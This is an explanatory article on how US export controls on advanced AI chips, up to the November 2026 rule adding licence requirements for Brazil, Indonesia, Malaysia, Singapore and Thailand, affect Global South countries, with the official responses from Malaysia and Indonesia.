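# Global South perspectives on AI governance and export controls on advanced chips

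## What is the Global South, and why does its access to AI depend on a few countries?

The Global South refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Very few of them make the specialised chips that modern artificial intelligence runs on. American companies design most of those chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and the US government decides which foreign sales need a licence. Until recently, it required licences mainly for sales to China and to countries it treated as security risks. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All five belong to the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations.

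### Who belongs to the Global South

There is no agreed list of countries in the Global South. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN body that deals with trade and poorer economies, counts Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. That definition includes the Gulf oil states and Singapore, whose income per head is among the highest in the world. The World Bank groups economies differently, by income alone. The term makes most sense as a political one, for countries that have often negotiated as a group with rich countries over trade, finance and technology, despite their differences.

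Much of that bargaining goes through the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven developing countries founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of UNCTAD's first conference in Geneva, and it kept the name as it grew to 134 members. By its own account, the G77 exists to promote the South's collective economic interests and strengthen its members' joint negotiating capacity in the UN system. Its chair speaks for the members, and the post rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay holds it for 2026.

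The Group of 77 lists China as a member, but China does not consider itself one, although it gives the group money and political support. The group therefore issues official statements in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". This matters for AI because China is the main target of American chip controls and is also home to Huawei, one of the world's largest designers of AI chips. When the group speaks about access to technology, it speaks jointly with a country that has its own dispute with the United States and a commercial interest in selling chips.

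Countries also leave the Group of 77. South Korea, a founding member, left in 1996 when it joined the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies. South Korean companies now supply most of the memory that AI chips need.

Some writers avoid the term "Global South". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation and whose people others have classed as ethnic minorities. The related phrase "Majority World" dates from the early 1990s and was a response to "Third World" and "developing world", which describe countries by what they lack. "Majority" emphasises that most people live in these countries and that the governments which set the rules represent a small part of humanity. Using the word makes a point about race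 and colonial history as well as income. "Global South" is more common in diplomacy.

Countries in the Global South want different things from AI because they start from such different positions. Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all belong to the G77 and can pay for large data centres, but they need permission to buy the chips to fill them. India has a large software industry, and Okolo and Raji say its growing AI capability challenges the established powers. Many African states host almost no AI chips and often face more immediate obstacles than getting a licence. Okolo and Raji cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide and 27% in low-income countries. A claim that chip controls harm "the Global South" may therefore be true of Malaysia but barely apply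 to Malawi, at least for now.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a large collection of numbers called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. To produce a sentence or classify an image, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, layer after layer. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these multiplications at once, while an AI chip has thousands of small calculating units working in parallel, with very fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. This processing power is called compute, and US rules measure it using a metric called total processing performance (TPP).

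The first of compute's two uses is training, which creates a model. The model's parameters begin as more or less random values. The computer feeds in examples, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often many more, linked to work as a single machine for weeks or months. Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 projection that training a prominent model would cost $1 billion by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere can afford.

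Inference, which means running a finished model, does not change the model's parameters. One request may need only one chip, or a handful, for a few seconds. But demand is continuous and rises with the number of users, so a country that wants AI in its hospitals, banks and schools needs a steady supply of compute even if nobody there trains a model.

A government short of chips therefore has some options. Companies in several countries publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and users of these models do not have to pay for the original training. A ministry or start-up can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the network, which is known as remote access. But there are few companies to rent from. According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at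 the end of 2025. Anyone who rents from a company depends on it and on the government whose laws it must follow.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Making an AI chip starts with its design. The five large designers that Epoch AI tracks are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and their chips account for most of the world's AI compute. The first four are American. Nvidia has no chip factories of its own, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has become the industry's main manufacturer of advanced AI processors.

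TSMC in turn depends on machines it cannot build. Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon discs, a technique called lithography, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that print with this light. A Tom's Hardware article of January 2026, reposted by SoylentNews, reported that the United States does not let extreme ultraviolet machines containing American technology go to China, even to factories that TSMC or South Korea's Samsung owns there. Chinese engineers had assembled their own machine, but it had not yet produced a chip. China has spent heavily on this effort for years, and few other developing countries could attempt it.

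AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted close to the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Two South Korean companies dominate this market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of revenue and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Kwon (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The wider market for DRAM, the working memory of all computers, is less concentrated. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron of the United States 21% and ChangXin of China 9%.

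Developing countries are also part of this chain. Malaysia has a long-established industry that assembles and tests chips, and Kwon notes that the country received 22% of South Korea's exports of high-bandwidth memory in September 2026. But companies can move assembly to another country with some trouble and expense, whereas they have no alternative to ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

A few governments hold something close to a veto over advanced AI chips because production needs every stage, and each of the hardest stages has at most three capable suppliers. Replacing one would take many years, so a government with authority over any of them can hold up the finished product. These governments also depend on each other. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress unless the allies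 that make memory and chipmaking equipment cooperate. In 2023, the United States persuaded Japan to restrict equipment exports, despite the worries of Japanese politicians and of companies with many Chinese customers.

South Africa briefly faced such a veto in September 2025. Its government, which recognises Beijing, had renamed Taiwan's representative offices and was pressing Taiwan to move the main one out of the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September Taiwan announced that 47 products, including integrated circuits and memory, would need approval before shipment to South Africa, according to the Daily Maverick opinion article *Unforced error* (2025). Taiwan had never before imposed chip controls on a country by itself. MyBroadband's *Good news about chip restrictions on South Africa* reports that Taiwan suspended the controls two days later and that its foreign ministry linked the decision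 to a South African request for talks.

Taiwan's controls never took effect, and it had sold South Africa only about $4 million worth of the listed goods in the previous year. China's foreign ministry pointed out that Chinese companies exported three times as many chips to South Africa as Taiwanese ones did, and offered to fill any gap. The threat was weak for ordinary chips, but it would be much stronger for the most advanced AI processors, because a buyer turned away by Taiwan has almost no other suppliers.

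### How export controls work

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters must consider what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item can fall under the regulations and still need no permission for a particular sale.

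When a sale needs permission, the seller must get a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or grant with conditions. For example, the terms for certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers so that no unauthorised party gains remote access.

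A licence exception lets an exporter sell without applying for a licence if the sale meets published conditions, which saves months of uncertainty. BIS can withdraw an exception, and companies that have built a business on it must then apply for licences. Something similar happened to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which for years could bring American equipment into their Chinese factories under a general authorisation. That authorisation expired at the end of 2025, and The Tech Portal's *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026) describes the yearly approvals that replaced it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now needs US approval each year to bring American equipment into its Nanjing plant, which makes chips for cars and household electronics.

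American export controls still apply after goods leave the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need its own licence, as may a transfer between two parties in the same foreign country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new requirements for the five countries cover these re-exports and transfers. The aim is to prevent diversion, which means passing chips on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Chips that stay in place can also come back under the licensing system. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world may need US authorisation if it begins to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

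The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls furthest. It applies American law to goods made entirely abroad, even if they contain no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the legal definition of a direct product as "the immediate product" of using a technology or a piece of software. The rule covers a foreign item if it was made directly with specified American technology or software, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology.

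Suppose a data centre in São Paulo orders advanced AI chips that engineers in Seoul designed with American software and a factory in Taiwan made with American equipment. Although the chips have never been in the United States, they are the direct product of American technology and belong to a class of chip that the rule covers. The advanced computing version of the rule now applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope. American law therefore applies to the sale. Since November, sales of such chips to Brazil have also needed a licence, unless the buyer qualifies for an exclusion reserved for companies with American headquarters.

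In August 2020 BIS created a version of the rule aimed at foreign-made goods in transactions involving the Chinese company Huawei. The law firm Akin Gump points out that BIS could apply this version to other companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements, by amending their entries. In December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* recounts, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, a product in which South Korea leads. Taiwan and South Korea have the factories, but their companies use American software and machines, so Washington can restrict what they sell and to whom. Because the rule's scope is worldwide, the legal groundwork already exists for extending licence requirements to countries not on the present lists. The National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule includes a mechanism for adding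 further destinations.

Other governments have begun to write matching laws. Taiwan does not yet treat unauthorised shipments of AI chips to China as a crime. In October 2026 its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, and tied the plan to commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

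### Export controls and AI governance

AI governance is a much wider term. It covers laws on how companies and public bodies may use AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. It also covers technical standards for testing or documenting systems, and international principles and declarations, such as those of the OECD, most of which are not binding. Developing countries write such rules as well. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji count 13 African states with national strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

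Unlike most other AI governance, export controls bind buyers abroad who have no say in them. A government's AI law regulates what happens on its own territory, and a state can decline to sign an international declaration. But a buyer in Jakarta has no vote on an American licensing rule and cannot opt out of it. AI laws are also generally meant to protect the people a system affects, while the chip controls are meant to keep computing power from countries the United States regards as adversaries.

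Under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight, an exporter must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter must presume that the chips are intended for a restricted use. To get American chips, data centres in developing countries will therefore have to vet their customers to a US standard, whatever their own parliaments have decided about AI.

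## How did American chip rules come to cover countries other than China?

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. By the end of 2026, BIS had written licence requirements that also covered Vietnam, much of the Middle East and Central Asia, Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Its usual reason was that Chinese companies could still buy or rent the chips elsewhere.

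### China first, then more than 40 other countries

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required exporters to get a licence before sending China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and many of the machines that make advanced chips. The stated aim was to keep China's armed forces from using American technology to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and its security services from using it for surveillance.

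BIS wrote this as an interim final rule. Such a rule takes effect on the dates it gives, and the agency reads public comments afterwards and may revise it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). BIS has used the same form for most of its later chip rules, so foreign companies and governments have usually been able to comment only after publication.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions whose slower connections kept them under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the test of connection speed and added a category for less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems.

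The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement well beyond China. American export law sorts countries into lettered groups, and BIS now required licences for exports to three of them, which together held more than 40 countries. Group D:1, for countries that raise national security concerns, included Vietnam and most of Central Asia. Group D:4, for missile technology concerns, included Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Group D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, included Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo as well as China. BIS left out a few members, such as Israel, that also appeared on its lists of trusted partners.

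BIS worried that Chinese buyers would get chips through these countries. But it had drawn up the country groups for other purposes, long before anyone controlled AI chips. A country could therefore come under the chip rules because of an old concern about missiles, without any finding that a company there had passed chips to China.

BIS also began to consider who owned the buyer. From 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it operated. The controls therefore applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia three years before they applied to Malaysia as a whole.

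### How the rules measure computing power

Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates it by multiplying how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The length matters because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. BIS uses the chip's theoretical peak speed and whichever number length gives the highest TPP.

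Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that figure by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, so the H100 has more than three times the threshold. Some chips below 4,800 are also in that category if they pack a lot of processing power into a small area, because buyers could otherwise get round the limit by linking many smaller chips.

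BIS measures a group of chips by its aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in the group. A typical server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,000.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered the whole world. The rule was meant to spread AI to users who raised no security or foreign policy concerns and to keep advanced American and allied technology from strategic competitors, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that countries and companies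 would get access to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security conditions.

The rule had three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 wealthy partners, which could import chips with few restrictions. Most of the partners were in Western Europe, and the others were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, including China, and BIS would refuse nearly all sales to them. Every other country was in the middle tier. That tier included rich countries such as Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Brazil, India and Kenya, but no developing country was in the top tier.

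Each middle-tier country had a cap of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. A few individual American data centres already held more. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

Many sales would not have counted towards the cap. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, which was enough for most universities and start-ups. Companies could also apply to become validated end users, whose security BIS had checked in advance. A company from the middle tier could get this status for one country at a time, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its country's cap.

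Companies from the top tier could get wider permission to build data centres across the middle tier, outside the country caps, if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. This suited the American hyperscalers, which already had most of their data centres at home. Where a company had its headquarters therefore affected how many chips it could install in Jakarta or Nairobi, as it does again under the November 2026 rule.

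Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners had both protested.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

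BIS's announcement did not change the law. In June 2026, the official online text of the regulation, in the eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), still required a licence to send the most powerful chips to "any destination worldwide". A supplier selling to Indonesia at that time was relying on BIS's promise not to apply the regulation. Some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule had restated older requirements, and companies were unsure whether those requirements still applied.

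Meanwhile the administration loosened the rules for China. In January 2026, after an announcement by President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips to China. According to the bureau's *News and Updates*, the seller had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

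In March 2026 the press reported a draft plan to require licences for AI chips worldwide again. BIS did not adopt the plan. In November it instead replaced the worldwide requirement still in its regulations with requirements for particular countries and uses.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies outside China. Reuters described this as a move to close a potential loophole, as relayed in Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). However, BIS said that the ownership requirement of November 2023 had applied all along, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, and that exporters had misunderstood the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding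 Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers containing advanced chips as well as the chips themselves.

The guidance left one large gap, because a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its Malaysian subsidiary but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without one.

In July 2026 BIS eased its rules for the United Arab Emirates, moving the country from the missile technology group to a group of close partners. BIS cited the country's role as a US defence partner and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence. At the same time, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its data-centre investments with investments in the United States.

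### November 2026: licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) that the November 2026 rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale take this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

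The new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand covers servers as well as chips. BIS will judge each application on its merits, considering American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). A Thai company's application may therefore depend partly on how the Thai government acts.

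Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The report is due on the first business day of the following month and must identify the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, any further users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how BIS will treat applications for other destinations. The summary below combines that treatment with the terms for the five countries and the UAE.

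| Destination | Does an exporter need a licence? | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumes refusal, but judges certain less powerful chips for China and Macau case by case |
| Other countries in the national security (D:1) and missile technology (D:4) groups | Yes, apart from some trusted partners | Presumes approval |
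| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved everyone involved in advance | Presumes approval |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent | Case by case |
| All other countries | Only if the sale comes under a worldwide control on particular users or uses | Depends on the control |

The written rules now set a harder test for a Brazilian company than for one in a country that Washington associates with missile risks. BIS says it will review H200 licence applications "case by case" for buyers in both Brazil and China, although it sets extra conditions for Chinese buyers. This wording does not indicate how many licences BIS will grant or whether decisions will take weeks or months.

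Some provisions concern chip designers. Since early 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. According to the National Law Review, the November rule removes two ways to show otherwise when the designer is based in one of the five countries or in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. A Malaysian or Brazilian start-up that wants a factory in Taiwan to make its most advanced design will generally need BIS to approve it as a designer first.

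### Why these five countries?

BIS said it added the five countries in response to concerns that people were diverting controlled equipment to countries and companies that should not have it, according to the text quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). But CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* found that Washington had not published a detailed explanation for each country.

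Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US government briefly explained Brazil's listing by pointing to the rapid growth of data centres there and to Huawei's Brazilian cloud business. Washington did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips, and neither reason is evidence that diversion has happened. The reasons suggest that BIS listed Brazil because chips might be diverted there as its data centres multiply.

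The public evidence for Southeast Asia is stronger but uneven. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the American broadcaster PBS that Chinese AI developers had been using American chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. CNA quotes her calling this a "shadow trade" that was technically legal. Malaysia has the region's best-known cluster of new data centres, in the state of Johor. The evidence is thinnest for Thailand, where CNA mentions little beyond the country's efforts to attract investment in data centres and cloud computing.

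Singapore is also a trading hub. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because suppliers ship them straight to their destination. This arrangement is common in international trade and is not evidence of smuggling, but it makes it harder to tell from sales records where the chips went.

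The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large buyer of Nvidia chips that has faced allegations that some of its chips may have reached China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that authorities in Singapore and the United States have been investigating, and that the company says its business is lawful. The case became front-page news in early November 2026, shortly before the rule came out, and an analyst quoted by CNA thought it had added to the political pressure on Washington. The allegations were still unresolved when the rule took effect.

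Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Reported cases may not be typical, since journalists and investigators have looked hardest at that region. There is no reliable count of diverted chips, and estimates of smuggling vary widely. Cloud companies also rarely disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

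Smuggling chips and renting them out are legally different, although officials often discuss them together. Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence is an offence, whereas renting out the same chip in Johor was generally legal until November 2026. A large Chinese presence in Malaysian data centres therefore shows that Chinese companies had access to American computing power, but not that anyone in Malaysia broke the law.

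### The worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies

The rule also directly restricts renting, in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. "Chinese" here again includes any company whose ultimate parent is in China. The limit also covers companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, such as Sudan, though few Sudanese companies could afford to rent that much.

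The new limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s at 15,800 each, or 95 eight-chip servers. The AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country was about 66 times as high, but it covered imports for all customers, while the new limit covers only what a data centre provides to Chinese and other restricted companies. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit. The limit allows fewer chips if they are newer, about 380 if each is twice as powerful as an H100.

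WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a single buyer order without a licence. It is also well below the thousands of chips developers use to train a leading model, so it restricts much ordinary commercial use.

A data centre cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of sites that share work over a network and operate as one. Holland & Knight explain that the limit also applies when the customer is an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one.

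An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This could matter to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which Exame links to a data-centre complex under construction at Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. The exception could cover choosing which videos to show a user, but not generating videos.

The limit also applies to American companies. Amazon or Microsoft can import chips into Brazil without a country licence, but would need permission to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP there.

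BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. It used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power fell outside export law, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It then supported the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill to bring remote access under export law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. In the November rule, BIS focused on the hardware instead. If a data centre starts using its chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, which needs a licence. WilmerHale say it is unclear whether existing law allows BIS to do all this.

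BIS also now says that some past arrangements were already illegal. In its view, a licence has long been required if a Chinese company was behind the purchase of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier arrangements contestable.

The licence requirement for the five countries has applied since 19 November. The only general allowance was for shipments already on their way that day, which had 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were already providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Some news reports mistook the 90-day period for a delay to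 the whole rule. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*, for example, says the rule takes effect 90 days after publication.

### Two orders in São Paulo

Suppose two cloud companies in São Paulo each order 100 identical servers with eight H100s apiece. One company is Brazilian and the other is the local subsidiary of an American company. Each order contains 800 chips, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12.6 million.

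The Brazilian company's supplier must apply to BIS, which considers the buyer, the purpose, Brazil's export controls and the Brazilian government's cooperation. Until BIS decides, the company cannot be sure when or whether the servers will arrive, and it may struggle to promise capacity to customers or to borrow against the project. A French or Japanese cloud company in São Paulo would be in the same position, because the exemption depends on having an American headquarters, not on coming from an allied country.

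The American subsidiary's supplier can ship immediately and records the sale in its next monthly report. The subsidiary does not have to file anything. A Brazilian hospital or university that rents these servers does not need a licence either.

Both suppliers must still find out who the data centre's customers are. Either company could rent 700 of its chips to a Chinese AI developer without exceeding the 12 million TPP limit, but if it planned to rent out all 800, the supplier would need a licence for that use. The American company therefore has an advantage over its Brazilian competitor in buying the chips, but is no freer to serve large Chinese customers.

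That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that President Trump has talked about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Anyone, including foreign governments and companies, may submit comments on the rule to BIS until 19 January 2027. According to Legal 500, BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with new licence requirements, restrictions on imports from those countries or a lower status under American export law.

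## How have the five countries named in the 2026 rule responded?

Officials in all five countries responded within two days of BIS announcing the rule on 16 November 2026. Most asked how the licences would work and how their companies could keep buying chips. The ministers who spoke publicly did not dispute Washington's right to set the requirement, though some Brazilian officials, speaking anonymously, did not rule out contesting it.

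China, the rule's target, reacted much more angrily than the five countries, which still expect to buy the chips. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security, and that China's commerce ministry hinted at retaliation.

### Malaysia

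Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, said that data centres wanting American AI chips would have to follow American rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. Malaysia had asked US officials to explain the licences and the limits on serving third parties. It was also investigating allegations that companies had re-exported chips from the country.

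Malaysia already had its own rule on re-exports. On 14 July 2025, the same ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US-origin AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, its 2010 export control law. Traders who knew or suspected that someone would misuse the chips had to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. Earlier that month, the press had reported that the US government was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, so the ministry may have hoped to prevent them.

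The permit rule applies when chips leave Malaysia. It does not give the government a record of who imports them or stop data centres from renting them to foreign customers. On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of importers so that customs officers could keep records and check whether the equipment later left the country (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). BIS will now collect much of this information through licence applications and the monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies, but that will not help Malaysia trace chips that arrived before 19 November.

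Johari also told data-centre operators to carry on with their projects, because the restrictions covered only the most advanced American chips. But the controls apply to the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and to nearly every chip a company would now choose for a large AI data centre. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding back AI servers for all four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. According to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro not to deliver customers' orders.

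### Indonesia

Indonesia's government came closest of the five to making an argument of principle. On 17 November Meutya Hafid, the communications and digital minister, told The Jakarta Post that Indonesia respected other countries' decisions, and that it was a friend of the United States and a non-aligned country, meaning one that does not take sides between rival great powers. Hafid also said that Indonesia's chip trade complied with international law.

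Hafid was defending Indonesia's own conduct. The American licensing rule is domestic law, and no treaty forbids an Indonesian data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company. Hafid did not accuse the United States of breaking international law, and offered to discuss the matter.

The next day the Government Communications Agency said that it was asking companies how the rule would affect them and was open to "technical dialogue" with its counterparts. It also said that Indonesia was developing a framework to prevent the diversion of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, told CNA that Indonesia was the only one of the four Southeast Asian countries without a dedicated system of strategic trade controls. According to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, a company in Indonesia may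 be able to re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences. This gap could count against Indonesian buyers when BIS judges their licence applications.

On 27 November Hafid announced three measures (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). The ministry would agree a common position with other parts of government, strengthen its oversight of digital infrastructure, and talk to US authorities about how the licences would work. As part of the second measure, Hafid urged data centres to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for. The data centres will have to do much of this anyway, because American exporters must now ask them how they check their customers.

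Hafid also said that the rule did not cover most AI services used by the public, including systems that recommend products or content. But the exception for recommendation systems applies only to the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies, so an Indonesian company still needs a licence to import advanced chips for its own recommendation system.

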